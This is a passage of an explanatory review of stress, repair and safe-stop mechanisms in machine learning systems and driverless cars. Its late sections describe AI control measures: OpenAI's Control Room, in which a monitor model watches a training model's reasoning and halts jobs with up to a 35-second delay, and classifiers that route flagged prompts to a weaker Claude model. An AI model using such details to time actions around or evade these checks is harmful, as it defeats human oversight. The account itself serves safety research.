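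In the first version, arousal kept rising while the user apologised, because the formula responded only to intensity and a sincere apology can be as intense as an insult. Adding tone to the formula fixed that, but the model's replies stayed defensive even after arousal had fallen. Sharma then added a recovery period, in which the model receives an instruction saying that the tension is over. This instruction sometimes appeared in the middle of an attack, so the third revision allows it only if the latest message isn't hostile, though a manipulative message in a warm tone still passes this check.

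The second failure is the reverse of what happened in the yeast that Krakowiak and colleagues altered. In those cells, the alarm stayed on after they had cleared their visible damage. Here, the alarm had switched off, but the behaviour it was supposed to control continued. Resetting a number outside the model didn't remove the earlier quarrel from the conversation, so the model could still read it.

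Sharma tested the final version on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, and had the same four models judge the replies. Replies with the controller were calmer in 15 of the 16 pairings of writer and judge, and the difference was significant in 13. The criterion Sharma had set in advance required all 16. On a five-point scale, the average improvement ranged from 1.48 for Gemini, the most reactive model without the controller, to 0.10 for GPT-5.5, which was already calm. In scripts with four hostile turns followed by three conciliatory ones, arousal rose and then fell with all four models.

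Sharma treats that rise and fall as the best evidence of a working feedback loop. But the formula lowers arousal whenever messages stop being hostile, so the fall mostly shows that the small model detected an apology. The controller also responds mainly to the user's messages, and these followed a fixed script, so a calmer reply couldn't make them less hostile. In the tests, the controller therefore worked more like feedforward with a fading memory than like negative feedback.

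The experiments also lack a more basic comparison, between the controller and a fixed instruction to stay calm. Sharma has planned that test but not yet run it, and the models without the controller had only a plain assistant prompt. A software fault during development suggests that a fixed instruction might achieve a good deal. The fault kept tone ratings from reaching the controller, so it never raised its guard, yet the system still passed its trial. Sharma attributes that result to the calm default instructions, the less random word choice and other fixed parts of the design. Language models did all the scoring, and Sharma, the sole author, founded the project and has withheld the constants and the test messages. The experiments show that the whole system calms some models, but not how much of that effect depends on a guard that rises and falls.

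## Can a model repair itself while it is in use?

Test-time adaptation updates some of a model's parameters while it is in use, unlike a conformal controller, which widens a forecaster's intervals without changing the forecaster. The inputs are unlabeled, so the updates can't be based on which answers were right. They need another target, most commonly the model's own confidence.

### Tent

Much of the later work builds on the method introduced in *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020). An image classifier receives a batch of images, often 64, and gives each one a probability for every class. Tent measures the entropy of these probabilities, which is low when the prediction is confident, using the semantic entropy formula with classes in place of meanings. It then changes the model to lower the batch's average entropy.

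Tent changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale each feature *x* inside the network in two steps:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad x' = \gamma\,\bar{x} + \beta$$

Normally μ and σ are the feature's average and spread in the training data. Tent recomputes them from the current batch, which can cancel out a general change such as lower contrast. It then slightly adjusts the scale γ and the offset β in whichever direction lowers the entropy. The scales and offsets make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and their new values take effect from the next batch.

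The idea is reasonable because more confident predictions are more often right, and corrupted images tend to raise entropy. On ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing μ and σ alone. But when Wang and colleagues used Tent to adapt a classifier of handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. Increasing a model's confidence may help little when most of its predictions are wrong to begin with.

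### From confidence to collapse

Take a cat-dog classifier with a score *s*, where a positive score means "dog" and *p* is the probability of a dog. Lowering the entropy moves the score by an amount proportional to

$$s\,p\,(1-p)$$

This has the same sign as *s*, so each image pushes the model towards the class it already favours, whether or not that class is correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that optimising a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to assign all the probability to the leading class. They rely on the batch to prevent this, because all its images share the same parameters, but that works only while the images push those parameters in different directions.

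Suppose that cats normally score −1.5 and dogs 1.5, in equal numbers, and that the method can adjust only one offset, which it adds to every score. The dogs' upward push on the offset then cancels the cats' downward push. Now suppose fog raises every score by 1, in a way that normalisation doesn't remove. Every animal is still classified correctly, but the upward push is now 0.18 and the downward push only 0.12, so the offset rises. That brings the cats' scores closer to zero and weakens their push further.

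| Offset | Cat score | Dog score | Average entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.47 | 100% |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 2.9 | 0.45 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0.15 | 50% |

Once the offset passes 0.5, the cats are classified as dogs and push the offset in the same direction as the dogs do. This is positive feedback, whereas negative feedback stabilizes a conformal threshold. Entropy, the only thing the method measures, improves throughout.

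*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly richer toy model with two features. With moderate noise, adaptation reached a good setting and stayed there. With stronger noise, it reached the same setting but then moved on to one with lower entropy and low accuracy. When this happens in a network with many classes, the network usually ends up assigning almost every image to a few of them. The paper defines collapse as accuracy falling below that of the same model without adaptation.

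Studies disagree on how soon this happens. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted photographs in ten classes, Press and colleagues ran Tent on 100 million images without a collapse, and *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports none in 256 batches. Yet the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) reports error rates above 50% after ten rounds of the corruptions. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 20.1% over twenty rounds, against 56.5% without adaptation. Differences in network, learning rate and batch size probably explain much of the disagreement, which is a problem for anyone who has to choose those settings without labels.

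### Filters and fixed resets

One remedy is to learn only from images that seem reliable. EATA, a successor to Tent, skips any image whose prediction has an entropy above a threshold, which is 0.4 × log 1,000, or about 2.76, when there are 1,000 classes. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, notes that adapting on such high-entropy images can hurt performance. EATA gives more weight to the remaining images the lower their entropy is. It also skips images whose predictions resemble the average of earlier ones, and it penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the original task.

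Press and colleagues tested these methods on their CCC benchmark, in which one corruption fades into another over 7.5 million images, ten times as many as in the usual test. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of a standard network called ResNet-50 at three levels of difficulty.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputing μ and σ only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
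| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| EATA's filters without its penalty | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Filtering alone didn't prevent collapse, because confident errors easily pass an entropy filter, and more errors pass as the model becomes more confident. The penalty helped a good deal here, but with a different network, a vision transformer, EATA scored 38.5% on the medium level, below the unadapted model's 42.0%. Recomputing μ and σ was safe because it carries nothing over from one batch to the next.

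RDumb, the simplest method in the table, keeps EATA's filters, drops the penalty and restores the original parameters every 1,000 batches. Resetting works because filtered adaptation reaches its best accuracy after about 200 batches and then declines more slowly than it rose, so each reset causes only a short stretch of poor predictions. On a separate set of corruptions, accuracy was 42.1% with resets every 125 batches, 46.7% with resets every 1,000 and 46.4% with resets every 2,000.

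A reset discards useful changes along with harmful ones. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) describes this trade-off in a small language model that kept training on text it had written itself. Resetting the model every 8 chunks of text largely contained the damage. With resets every 32 chunks, the gap between the model and a version that made no such updates was eleven times as large. But resetting every 8 chunks kept only 44.1% of the benefit of adapting.

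### Resetting when something looks wrong

Resets on a fixed schedule happen regardless of the model's state. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) replaces the schedule with two detectors. One tracks the entropy of the predictions, and the other tracks how far the predicted probabilities have moved from a running reference. Each triggers a reset when its current value is more than about 2.5 moving standard deviations from its moving average.

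On the medium level of CCC, full resets averaged 44.2% accuracy when triggered by entropy and 43.8% when triggered by the other detector, compared with 41.6% for RDumb. Soft resets, which move the parameters only part of the way back, averaged 41.7% with either detector, practically the same as RDumb. Mishra reports gains of 3 to 5 points in the text, but the results table shows gains of 2.1 to 2.6. About three quarters of the gain from entropy-triggered full resets came on the streams where the corruption changed fastest.

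That pattern suggests these detectors respond to sudden changes in entropy rather than to damage. A switch from fog to snow shifts the entropy whether or not the model is damaged, while a slow collapse can go undetected because the moving average shifts with it, the same weakness as in Frank's small anomaly circuits. SAR, another successor to Tent, uses a fixed threshold and resets when its average entropy falls below 0.2, but this can fail too. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) reports that SAR's accuracy fell to 13.9% on one corruption without triggering a reset. In a continuous run, SAR reset about nine thousand times, each time to a saved model that was already degraded. A different detector, which made the model re-classify a stored set of images balanced across the classes, caught the failure on the single corruption with one reset and recovered seven points of accuracy.

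### How much to reset

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, look for the main symptom of collapse, predictions that bunch together on a few classes. For each batch *t*, their method averages the logits of all the images, uses softmax to turn the result into a probability for each class *c*, and computes the concentration

$$C_t = \sum_c \hat{p}_c \log \hat{p}_c$$

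Concentration is the negative entropy of the average prediction across a batch. With four classes, it is −1.39 when predictions are spread evenly, −0.59 when 85% fall on one class and 5% on each of the others, and 0 when all fall on one class. Confident predictions for many different classes average out to a low concentration, so this measure, unlike Tent's entropy, can distinguish a healthy, confident model from a collapsed one. On the hard level of CCC, the correlation between concentration and accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88.

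The method also keeps a moving average of the concentration,

$$\bar{C}_t = \mu_C\,\bar{C}_{t-1} + (1-\mu_C)\,C_t$$

and resets as soon as C_t exceeds the previous average. The average starts at a deliberately high value, which prevents early resets, and returns to that value after each reset. If the images themselves are mostly of one class for a long time, the average rises too, so the imbalance doesn't keep triggering resets.

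The share of the network's layers that the method resets depends on the size of the excess:

$$r_t = r_0 + \lambda_r\,(C_t - \bar{C}_{t-1})$$

Here r₀ is the minimum share of layers to reset, λ_r sets how steeply the share grows with the excess, and r_t can't exceed 1. With made-up values of r₀ = 0.2 and λ_r = 0.5, the method resets 30% of the layers at an excess of 0.2 and all of them at an excess of 1.6, so its response is graded, like the cell's. It starts at the output end, where earlier studies found that wrong labels do damage first.

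The model still loses some useful learning, so another term in the training objective pulls important parameters back towards their averages over earlier stretches of the run. This pull grows with the square of the share of images on which the adapted and original models disagree.

Lim and colleagues added their method to ROID, an adaptation method that keeps blending the original parameters back in. The table again shows accuracy on CCC, in percent.

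| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with resets every 1,000 batches | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with adaptive, partial resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

The "44.12% improvement" in the paper's introduction is a relative gain. Accuracy rose by 6.8 percentage points, from 15.4% to 22.2%. Both the timing and the extent of the resets contributed to this gain. In a smaller test on the hard level, accuracy fell from 21.4% to 17.2% with a fixed schedule, and to 16.0% when every reset covered the whole network. Partial resets also let the model build on what it had already learned. Its accuracy rose from 35.7% to 43.0% as it encountered the same four corruptions twenty times, but barely changed with fixed, full resets.

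The method will sometimes reset a healthy model. In steady conditions the moving average falls towards the current concentration until an ordinary fluctuation exceeds it. Lim and colleagues argue that this does little harm, and in one test more false alarms raised accuracy. They also tuned the settings on a small part of the hard level, where the gains are largest. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that with a vision transformer on the hard level, every method that resets does worse than plain ROID. In contrast, Lim and colleagues found accuracy of 14.3% for plain ROID and 28.1% with their resets. Their plain ROID results varied by about 8 points between runs, so it may have collapsed in some runs and not in others.

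### A better objective

*Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Han, Na and Hwang, 2025) changes the objective that causes collapse, whereas resets treat collapse after it starts. The model is given each image whole and with increasing portions hidden, such as 10% and 20%, chosen to cover the main object. One part of the objective makes the predictions for the more hidden versions match those for the less hidden ones. The other penalises the model unless its predictions are more certain, by a set margin, when more of the object is visible. A model that gives every image the same fully confident answer can't avoid this penalty.

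On one pass through 15 corruptions of ImageNet, the average error was 55.8% without adaptation, 51.0% with Tent and 39.2% with ranked entropy minimisation. A model that learned from the correct labels during the test had an error of 35.7%, so ranked entropy minimisation closed most of the gap between the unadapted model and this one. Lim and colleagues later ran ranked entropy minimisation on CCC. It beat their own method on the easy and medium levels, with accuracies of 66.2% and 58.0%, but on the hard level it averaged 11.0%, below the 14.8% of the unadapted model. Its objective seems to make collapse less likely but does not rule it out.

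### An agent with a stress variable

Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, proposes something closer to a cell's alarm, for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. The agent predicts its future reward at every step. When the outcome is worse than predicted by an amount *d*, a variable called stress, σ, goes up, and the learning rate α goes up with it:

$$\sigma \leftarrow 0.95\,\sigma + 0.05\,d, \qquad \alpha = \alpha_{base}\,(1 + 5\tanh\sigma)$$

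If the outcome is as good as predicted or better, *d* is zero. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the learning rate can't exceed six times its base value.

The main test was CartPole, a simulation in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. After 500 episodes, Tiwari roughly tripled gravity and doubled the mass of the pole. Stress rose from 0 to 3.5, and the learning rate increased to about six times its base value. The agent regained 90% of its performance within 50 episodes, while a standard agent never recovered.

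However, stress didn't go back down. It settled at about 4.0, where the formula keeps the learning rate at 99.9% of its maximum. Tiwari attributes this to the heavier pole remaining less predictable. The high learning rate may also have kept stress up by unsettling the agent's predictions, which would be another case of positive feedback. Either way, the response did not limit itself in this test. Similarly, Hsf1 stayed active in the yeast that Krakowiak and colleagues altered, even though the cells cleared their visible damage.

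The evidence for the method is weak. Before the change, the standard agent's learning rate had decayed almost to zero, less than a hundredth of the stressed agent's, so the agent was almost certain to fail. A version without the stress signal also failed, which suggests that a faster learning rate helped, but Tiwari gives no figures for that version. The most useful comparison would be an agent with a constantly high learning rate, since the stressed agent nearly became one, but the paper doesn't include it. The experiment also used only five random seeds. Tiwari writes that the learning rate doubled after stress crossed a threshold of 0.8, but the formula has no threshold and gives more than a fourfold increase at that level.

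### What repair aims at

A chaperone can help repair a heat-damaged protein without a separate record of its working shape, because heat unfolds the chain but leaves the order of its amino acids intact, and that order determines the shape. In a model, once an update has overwritten a parameter, the new value doesn't indicate the old one, so the only reference is a saved copy.

Some methods let even that reference drift. In a common design, a "student" model learns to agree with a "teacher", whose parameters are a moving average of the student's. Sójka and colleagues show that the original parameters' direct contribution to the teacher is multiplied by β, usually 0.999, at each step. After 5,000 steps it is below 1%, and the teacher consists almost entirely of what the student has learned from it, including errors. When they froze the teacher at its original parameters, accuracy on CCC with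 one simple objective rose from 1.6% to 27.2%, compared with 16.8% without adaptation. But freezing the teacher also cut the accuracy of CoTTA, a well-known method of this kind, from 52.8% to 35.4% on twenty rounds of ImageNet-C.

A saved copy of a model also differs as a reference from a protein's sequence. A refolded enzyme can do its job again, but a reset model is only as good as it was before it adapted, which may be very poor under a severe shift because the saved copy worked well on different data. In that respect, a reset is more like replacing a protein from its gene than refolding it.

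### When to stop repairing

Adaptation should stop when the adapted model does no better than the saved copy. Checking this requires some evidence from outside the adapting model, because adaptation can hide the problem. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasting models that adapt to true values as they arrive. After a lasting change in conditions, the adapted model's errors soon fell within its own monitor's normal range, but a frozen copy's errors stayed high, revealing the change. The frozen copy also forecast better than the adapted model in 29 of 30 comparisons with realistic delays in feedback.

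Without the correct labels, an alarm has to estimate the error rate. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) estimate it from the share of images on which the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. Because Tent makes a model overconfident, they recalibrate the threshold after every update, using 1,000 labelled examples saved from before deployment. The alarm goes off when even a cautious estimate of the average error exceeds the original error by a set tolerance, usually 5 percentage points. It went off within 25 batches under severe noise and did not go off on ordinary images. It also went off when the team used a very high learning rate to make the model collapse.

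The alarm can be slow because it averages over the whole period since deployment. If a model works well for 1,000 batches and then its error rate jumps by 80 percentage points, the average takes another 67 batches to rise by 5 points. Schirmer and colleagues accept that such delays may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one. A designer could shorten them by averaging over a recent window, but this would cause more false alarms.

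If the saved copy is also inadequate, a reset won't help, and the system should stop doing the task. This happens on the hard level of CCC, where ResNet-50 with Lim and colleagues' resets was still wrong on nearly four in five images. That was a record result on the benchmark, but it is useless for most purposes. Frequent resets are also a reason to stop, because a model that needs another reset soon after the last is not being repaired. SAR's recovery rule had no limit on the number of resets, so it could restore a degraded model thousands of times.

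Repair without labels is the wrong response to some shifts. Adapting to an image from a new class can only make the model more confident in one of its old labels. Pure concept drift doesn't change the distribution of inputs, so Tent could only have made the Michigan sepsis model more confident that fever meant bacterial sepsis.

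## How do machines hand over control or stop safely?

The Michigan hospital could switch off its sepsis model because nurses and doctors were still watching the patients. A driverless car on a fast road has nobody standing by, so its backup must be on board and ready before anything goes wrong. Engineers call this run-time assurance, in which a separate component monitors an untrusted controller and overrides it when it is about to do something dangerous.

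### The Simplex architecture

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the classic design, Simplex, which has four parts. The primary controller does the job well but may be too complex to verify, as a neural network usually is. The backup controller is simple enough that engineers can prove what it will do. A monitor checks for trouble, and a switch passes control between the two controllers.

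Deciding when to switch to the backup controller is hard. *Certified Control* (2021) distinguishes a safe region, which contains every state without a collision or other unacceptable outcome, from a smaller recovery region inside it. The backup controller can keep the system safe from anywhere in the recovery region. The switch has to happen at the edge of that region, because switching at the edge of the safe region is usually too late.

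Braking is the simplest example. Suppose a car is travelling at *v* metres per second, its brakes start to work τ seconds after the monitor steps in, and they then slow it by *a* metres per second every second. The distance it needs is

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop. If a stationary lorry is 30 metres ahead, the car is still in the safe region because it hasn't hit anything, but it left the recovery region 20 metres ago. It will hit the lorry at about 14 metres per second.

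A monitor that checks only at intervals also needs a margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method of shrinking the recovery region by the most that the state could change between two checks. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the primary controller can accelerate by 3 metres per second every second, then by the next check the car could be 2 metres closer and moving at 20.3 metres per second. It would then need 51.4 metres to stop, so the backup should take over at about 53.4 metres.

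This calculation depends on the brakes and the road, but not on how good the primary controller is. The guarantee would still hold without an out-of-distribution detector, even if the controller faced inputs unlike anything in its training data.

| Speed (metres per second) | Distance needed on a dry road | On a wet road, with half the deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 m | 25 m |
| 20 | 50 m | 90 m |
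| 30 | 105 m | 195 m |

A monitor set for dry roads would still hand over at 53.4 metres in the rain, and the car would hit the lorry at 13.5 metres per second. So distribution shift can make Simplex fail too, by changing the physics that the engineers assumed. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that broken parts can also change how a system moves so much that the original design no longer works.

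In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe a system that works out the recovery region during operation, to suit current conditions, and chooses among several backup controllers. Assuming a wet road at all times would be safe, but the backup would keep taking over unnecessarily. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults, and it protected a mobile robot whose primary controller had learned by imitation, though it still has to identify the current conditions.

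The recovery region partly resembles what Hsf1 responds to. A car that is 60 metres from the lorry and needs 50 to stop has 10 metres to spare, much as a cell has spare Hsp70. In both cases, running out of the reserve triggers the response.

### When the safety filter is itself a guess

Nobody can write down the recovery region of a robot that steers by camera images, so researchers train a network to estimate it. This brings back the problem Simplex was supposed to avoid, because the estimate is least reliable in situations that were rare in training.

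*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* tries to manage this with a method called ACoFi. The network estimates a safety value *Q*, roughly how far the robot will stay from any obstacle if it takes the proposed action and then acts as safely as it can. An ordinary learned filter overrides the action when *Q* falls below a small fixed threshold ε. ACoFi checks each estimate one step later, when a new image has arrived and the network can compute an updated value *R*. It records how much too optimistic the first estimate was:

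$$S_t = \max(Q_t - R_t,\; 0)$$

The rule of Gibbs and Candès then turns these scores into a moving margin *q*, and the robot may take the proposed action only if

$$Q > q + \gamma\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)\,\ell$$

Here ℓ is the current distance to the nearest obstacle and γ is a constant, 0.98 in the experiments, so the last term is small. After repeated overoptimistic estimates, *q* grows and the filter intervenes sooner. If these estimates continue long enough, *q* becomes infinite and the backup takes over regardless of the estimate.

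One test used a simulated car that had been trained at a constant speed with exact steering. The table gives the average number of steps, out of about 600, in which its estimated safety was below the limit.

| Condition | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Speed varies at random | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Steering varies at random | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
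| Both vary | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

A harder test added movable obstacles and ran for 1,000 steps. Without a filter, the robot spent 287 steps below the limit and reached 5.9 goals. The fixed threshold reduced these to 140 steps and 1.2 goals. With ACoFi, the robot spent 20 to 54 steps below the limit and reached 0.8 to 1.3 goals, depending on the target error rate. ACoFi is clearly the better filter, but both filters cut the number of goals reached by roughly four fifths.

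These figures count steps the network classified as unsafe, not collisions. The feedback also relies partly on the network's own estimate for the next step, so it may not detect an error that persists from one step to the next. The paper calls its guarantee soft because it limits only how often, in the long run, the safety estimate is too optimistic by more than the margin. It doesn't rule out a dangerous mistake at any particular step. The backup is only the safest behaviour the network has learned, and nobody has verified it.

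### The minimal risk condition

A road vehicle's last resort is usually to stop. The engineering body SAE International defines the levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. It uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle can't or shouldn't finish its trip. A vehicle can reach this state by stopping in its lane, pulling off the road or driving back to a depot. At level 3, a person is expected to take over and bring the vehicle to this state if necessary, while at levels 4 and 5 the vehicle must be able to reach it alone.

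UN Regulation 157 requires an automated lane keeping system to ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond for at least ten seconds, the system starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", slowing the car to a stop at a rate normally no greater than 4 m/s². Braking at that limit from 20 m/s takes 5 seconds and 50 metres.

SAE's definition measures risk only in terms of crashes, so it leaves out the harm done when a stopped car holds up an ambulance. A city may have hundreds of cars following the same rule.

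### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, though, a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for a reply. Waymo introduced these checks early on, when it had far fewer cars.

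According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the state's utilities commission, lights started going out around noon without causing the cars notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars sat at dark intersections waiting for them. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended service and began parking the cars or calling them back. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

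A rough calculation shows how a backlog can appear so suddenly. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Suppose they all serve 800 cars and each reply takes a minute, so they can answer at most 70 requests a minute. If each car sends one request an hour, about 13 arrive every minute and hardly any car waits. The team can just about keep up even if each car sends a request after every 11 minutes of driving. But if each car sends one after every 5 minutes of driving, the team needs 800/70, or 11.4, minutes to answer every car once. Each car spends 5 of those minutes driving, 1 getting its reply and the other 5.4 waiting, so more than half the fleet is stopped at any moment.

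Waymo's cars logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, but in the rest, up to 64 cases, someone had to fetch it. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, but stopped cars add to congestion, so some stops probably led to others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so Waymo may have to free them in a particular order.

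*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four. Waymo had already suspended the service when reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., and clearing the streets took hours. The city acknowledges that its records can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

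Each car's decision to wait was defensible. Under Chow's rule, if a bad crossing counts as a loss of 1 and a short wait on a quiet street as a loss of 0.01, a car should go only when it is 99% sure the crossing is safe. But if hundreds of cars are waiting and the streets are jammed, one more stopped car might count as a loss of 0.1, and 90% would be enough. Chow's rule assumes the loss from waiting is fixed, but here it depended on how many other cars were waiting, which no car could work out by itself.

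Waymo's changes fit this diagnosis. It added an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The alert detects a problem that exists only at the level of the fleet, and the marking makes each car less cautious when caution causes the most disruption. Reducing caution is sensible if the cars handle dark intersections well, but the count of 7,000 crossings doesn't show how close any of them came to an accident.

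At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and agreed with officials that it relied too much on first responders to move its cars, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the city's supervisors doubted that the promised changes were enough.

Later events gave them some support. On 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of Waymo cars. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that some ran out of power and needed towing. Those cars had used up the energy they needed to start again. In November, Waymo paused its service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time, the company said it had tracked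 the storm and cut the size of its fleet beforehand (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). The cut was a graded, feedforward response by the fleet as a whole, though it wasn't deep enough to prevent the jams.

### Handing over to a weaker language model

A chatbot can also hand over to a backup. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, classifiers screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that in Anthropic's own apps, a flagged prompt went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Customers using the programming interface got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback.

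This resembles Simplex, but it responds to suspected misuse rather than distribution shift. A strange but harmless prompt would stay with Fable 5 even if the model might handle it badly, while an easy biology question might go to Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved that the backup is safe, either. It offers protection because it is less capable, so a dangerous answer from it should be less useful to the person who asked.

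For honest users, the fallback is much better than a refusal. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the combined system scored 93%, compared with 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. But the handover could be hard to notice because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded it in a separate log and not in the answer. A user might have trusted the older model's work as if it were the newer one's.

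Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, bring run-time assurance closer to its original form for agents that use software tools. The model proposes an action, and a separate program called a harness can accept, rewrite, delay or stop it before it takes effect. Zhong and Zhu prove that a harness can lose its safety guarantee if it considers only the current state and not how the agent got there. For example, suppose an agent proposes to retry a payment, and the harness has no record of the first attempt and no way to check whether it went through. The harness has no safe choice, because allowing the retry could pay the bill twice and blocking it could leave the bill unpaid.

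Zhong and Zhu also treat safety and progress separately, because a harness can keep an agent safe indefinitely by stalling it. The cars waiting at dark intersections had the same problem.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI announced a more drastic measure in November 2026. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every model job on the company's research infrastructure and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system doesn't cover OpenAI's public services, which the company handles separately.

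*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI's Control Room system stops a training job. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, depending on the risk, either raises an alarm or pauses the job. To pause it, the monitoring model sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it doesn't. A cache in the permission system can delay the stop by up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to shorten.

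In the braking formula, 35 seconds would be the reaction time τ. An agent that takes one action a second could take 35 more after the decision to stop it. The monitor therefore has to step in well before serious harm, unless 35 actions can't do much in the agent's environment. A halt also doesn't undo anything, so a half-finished change to a database stays half finished.

Control Room is designed to fail closed. If it breaks down, or someone disables or tampers with it, it refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. That makes sense for research, where an unnecessary stop mostly wastes time and computing power, but in a taxi fleet the same rule could mean that one broken server stops hundreds of cars.

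### How much stress can an agent take?

To set a stopping point, a designer first needs to know how much disturbance a system can tolerate. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) proposes a measure of this tolerance for embodied agents, which act through a real or simulated body. The researchers tested ten such agents in a simulator on 400 household tasks, such as finding and moving objects. They disturbed the objects, the physical conditions and the wording of the instructions, at a severity λ between 0 and 1.

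At each severity, they compare the agent with a minimum standard for progress, completed subgoals, effort spent on recovery, stability and safety. Each comparison gives a ratio *r*, which is at least 1 if the agent meets the standard. The margin is the average of the *K* lowest ratios, minus 1:

$$M(\lambda) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_{(j)}(\lambda) - 1$$

The stress capacity is the highest severity at which this margin is still zero or more. It ranged from 0.21 for the agent AgentEvolver to 0.85 for CoPAL, although their overall success rates were much closer, at 49% and 56%. Another agent had a capacity of 0.72 but succeeded at only 22% of its tasks, so stress capacity measures something other than skill.

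The average can hide a serious failure. If the ratios are 0.7, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8 and *K* is 3, the margin is about 0.03 and the agent passes, even if the 0.7 is the safety ratio. The paper also defines a stricter margin that uses only the lowest ratio. That margin would be −0.3 here. A stopping rule should probably use the stricter margin, at least for safety.

Tolerating more stress also required more effort. The researchers added a monitor that detected when the agent was waiting without making progress and instructed it to do something useful or end the task. Completion in the stress tests rose from 83% to 92%, but the measure of recovery effort rose from 37 to 100. An agent with a high stress capacity may therefore put a great deal of effort into tasks it would do better to hand over.

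### What each kind of stop leaves behind

| Step | What triggers it | What ends it | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower protein production | Any of four sensor enzymes | GADD34 and CReP | A living cell that makes less protein |
| Spore | Continued starvation | Nutrients | A dormant spore and a dead mother cell |
| Apoptosis | Lasting stress and misfolded protein | Nothing | A gap that other cells can fill |
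| Simplex backup | The edge of the recovery region | A return to safe conditions, if the design allows it | A slower or stopped machine |
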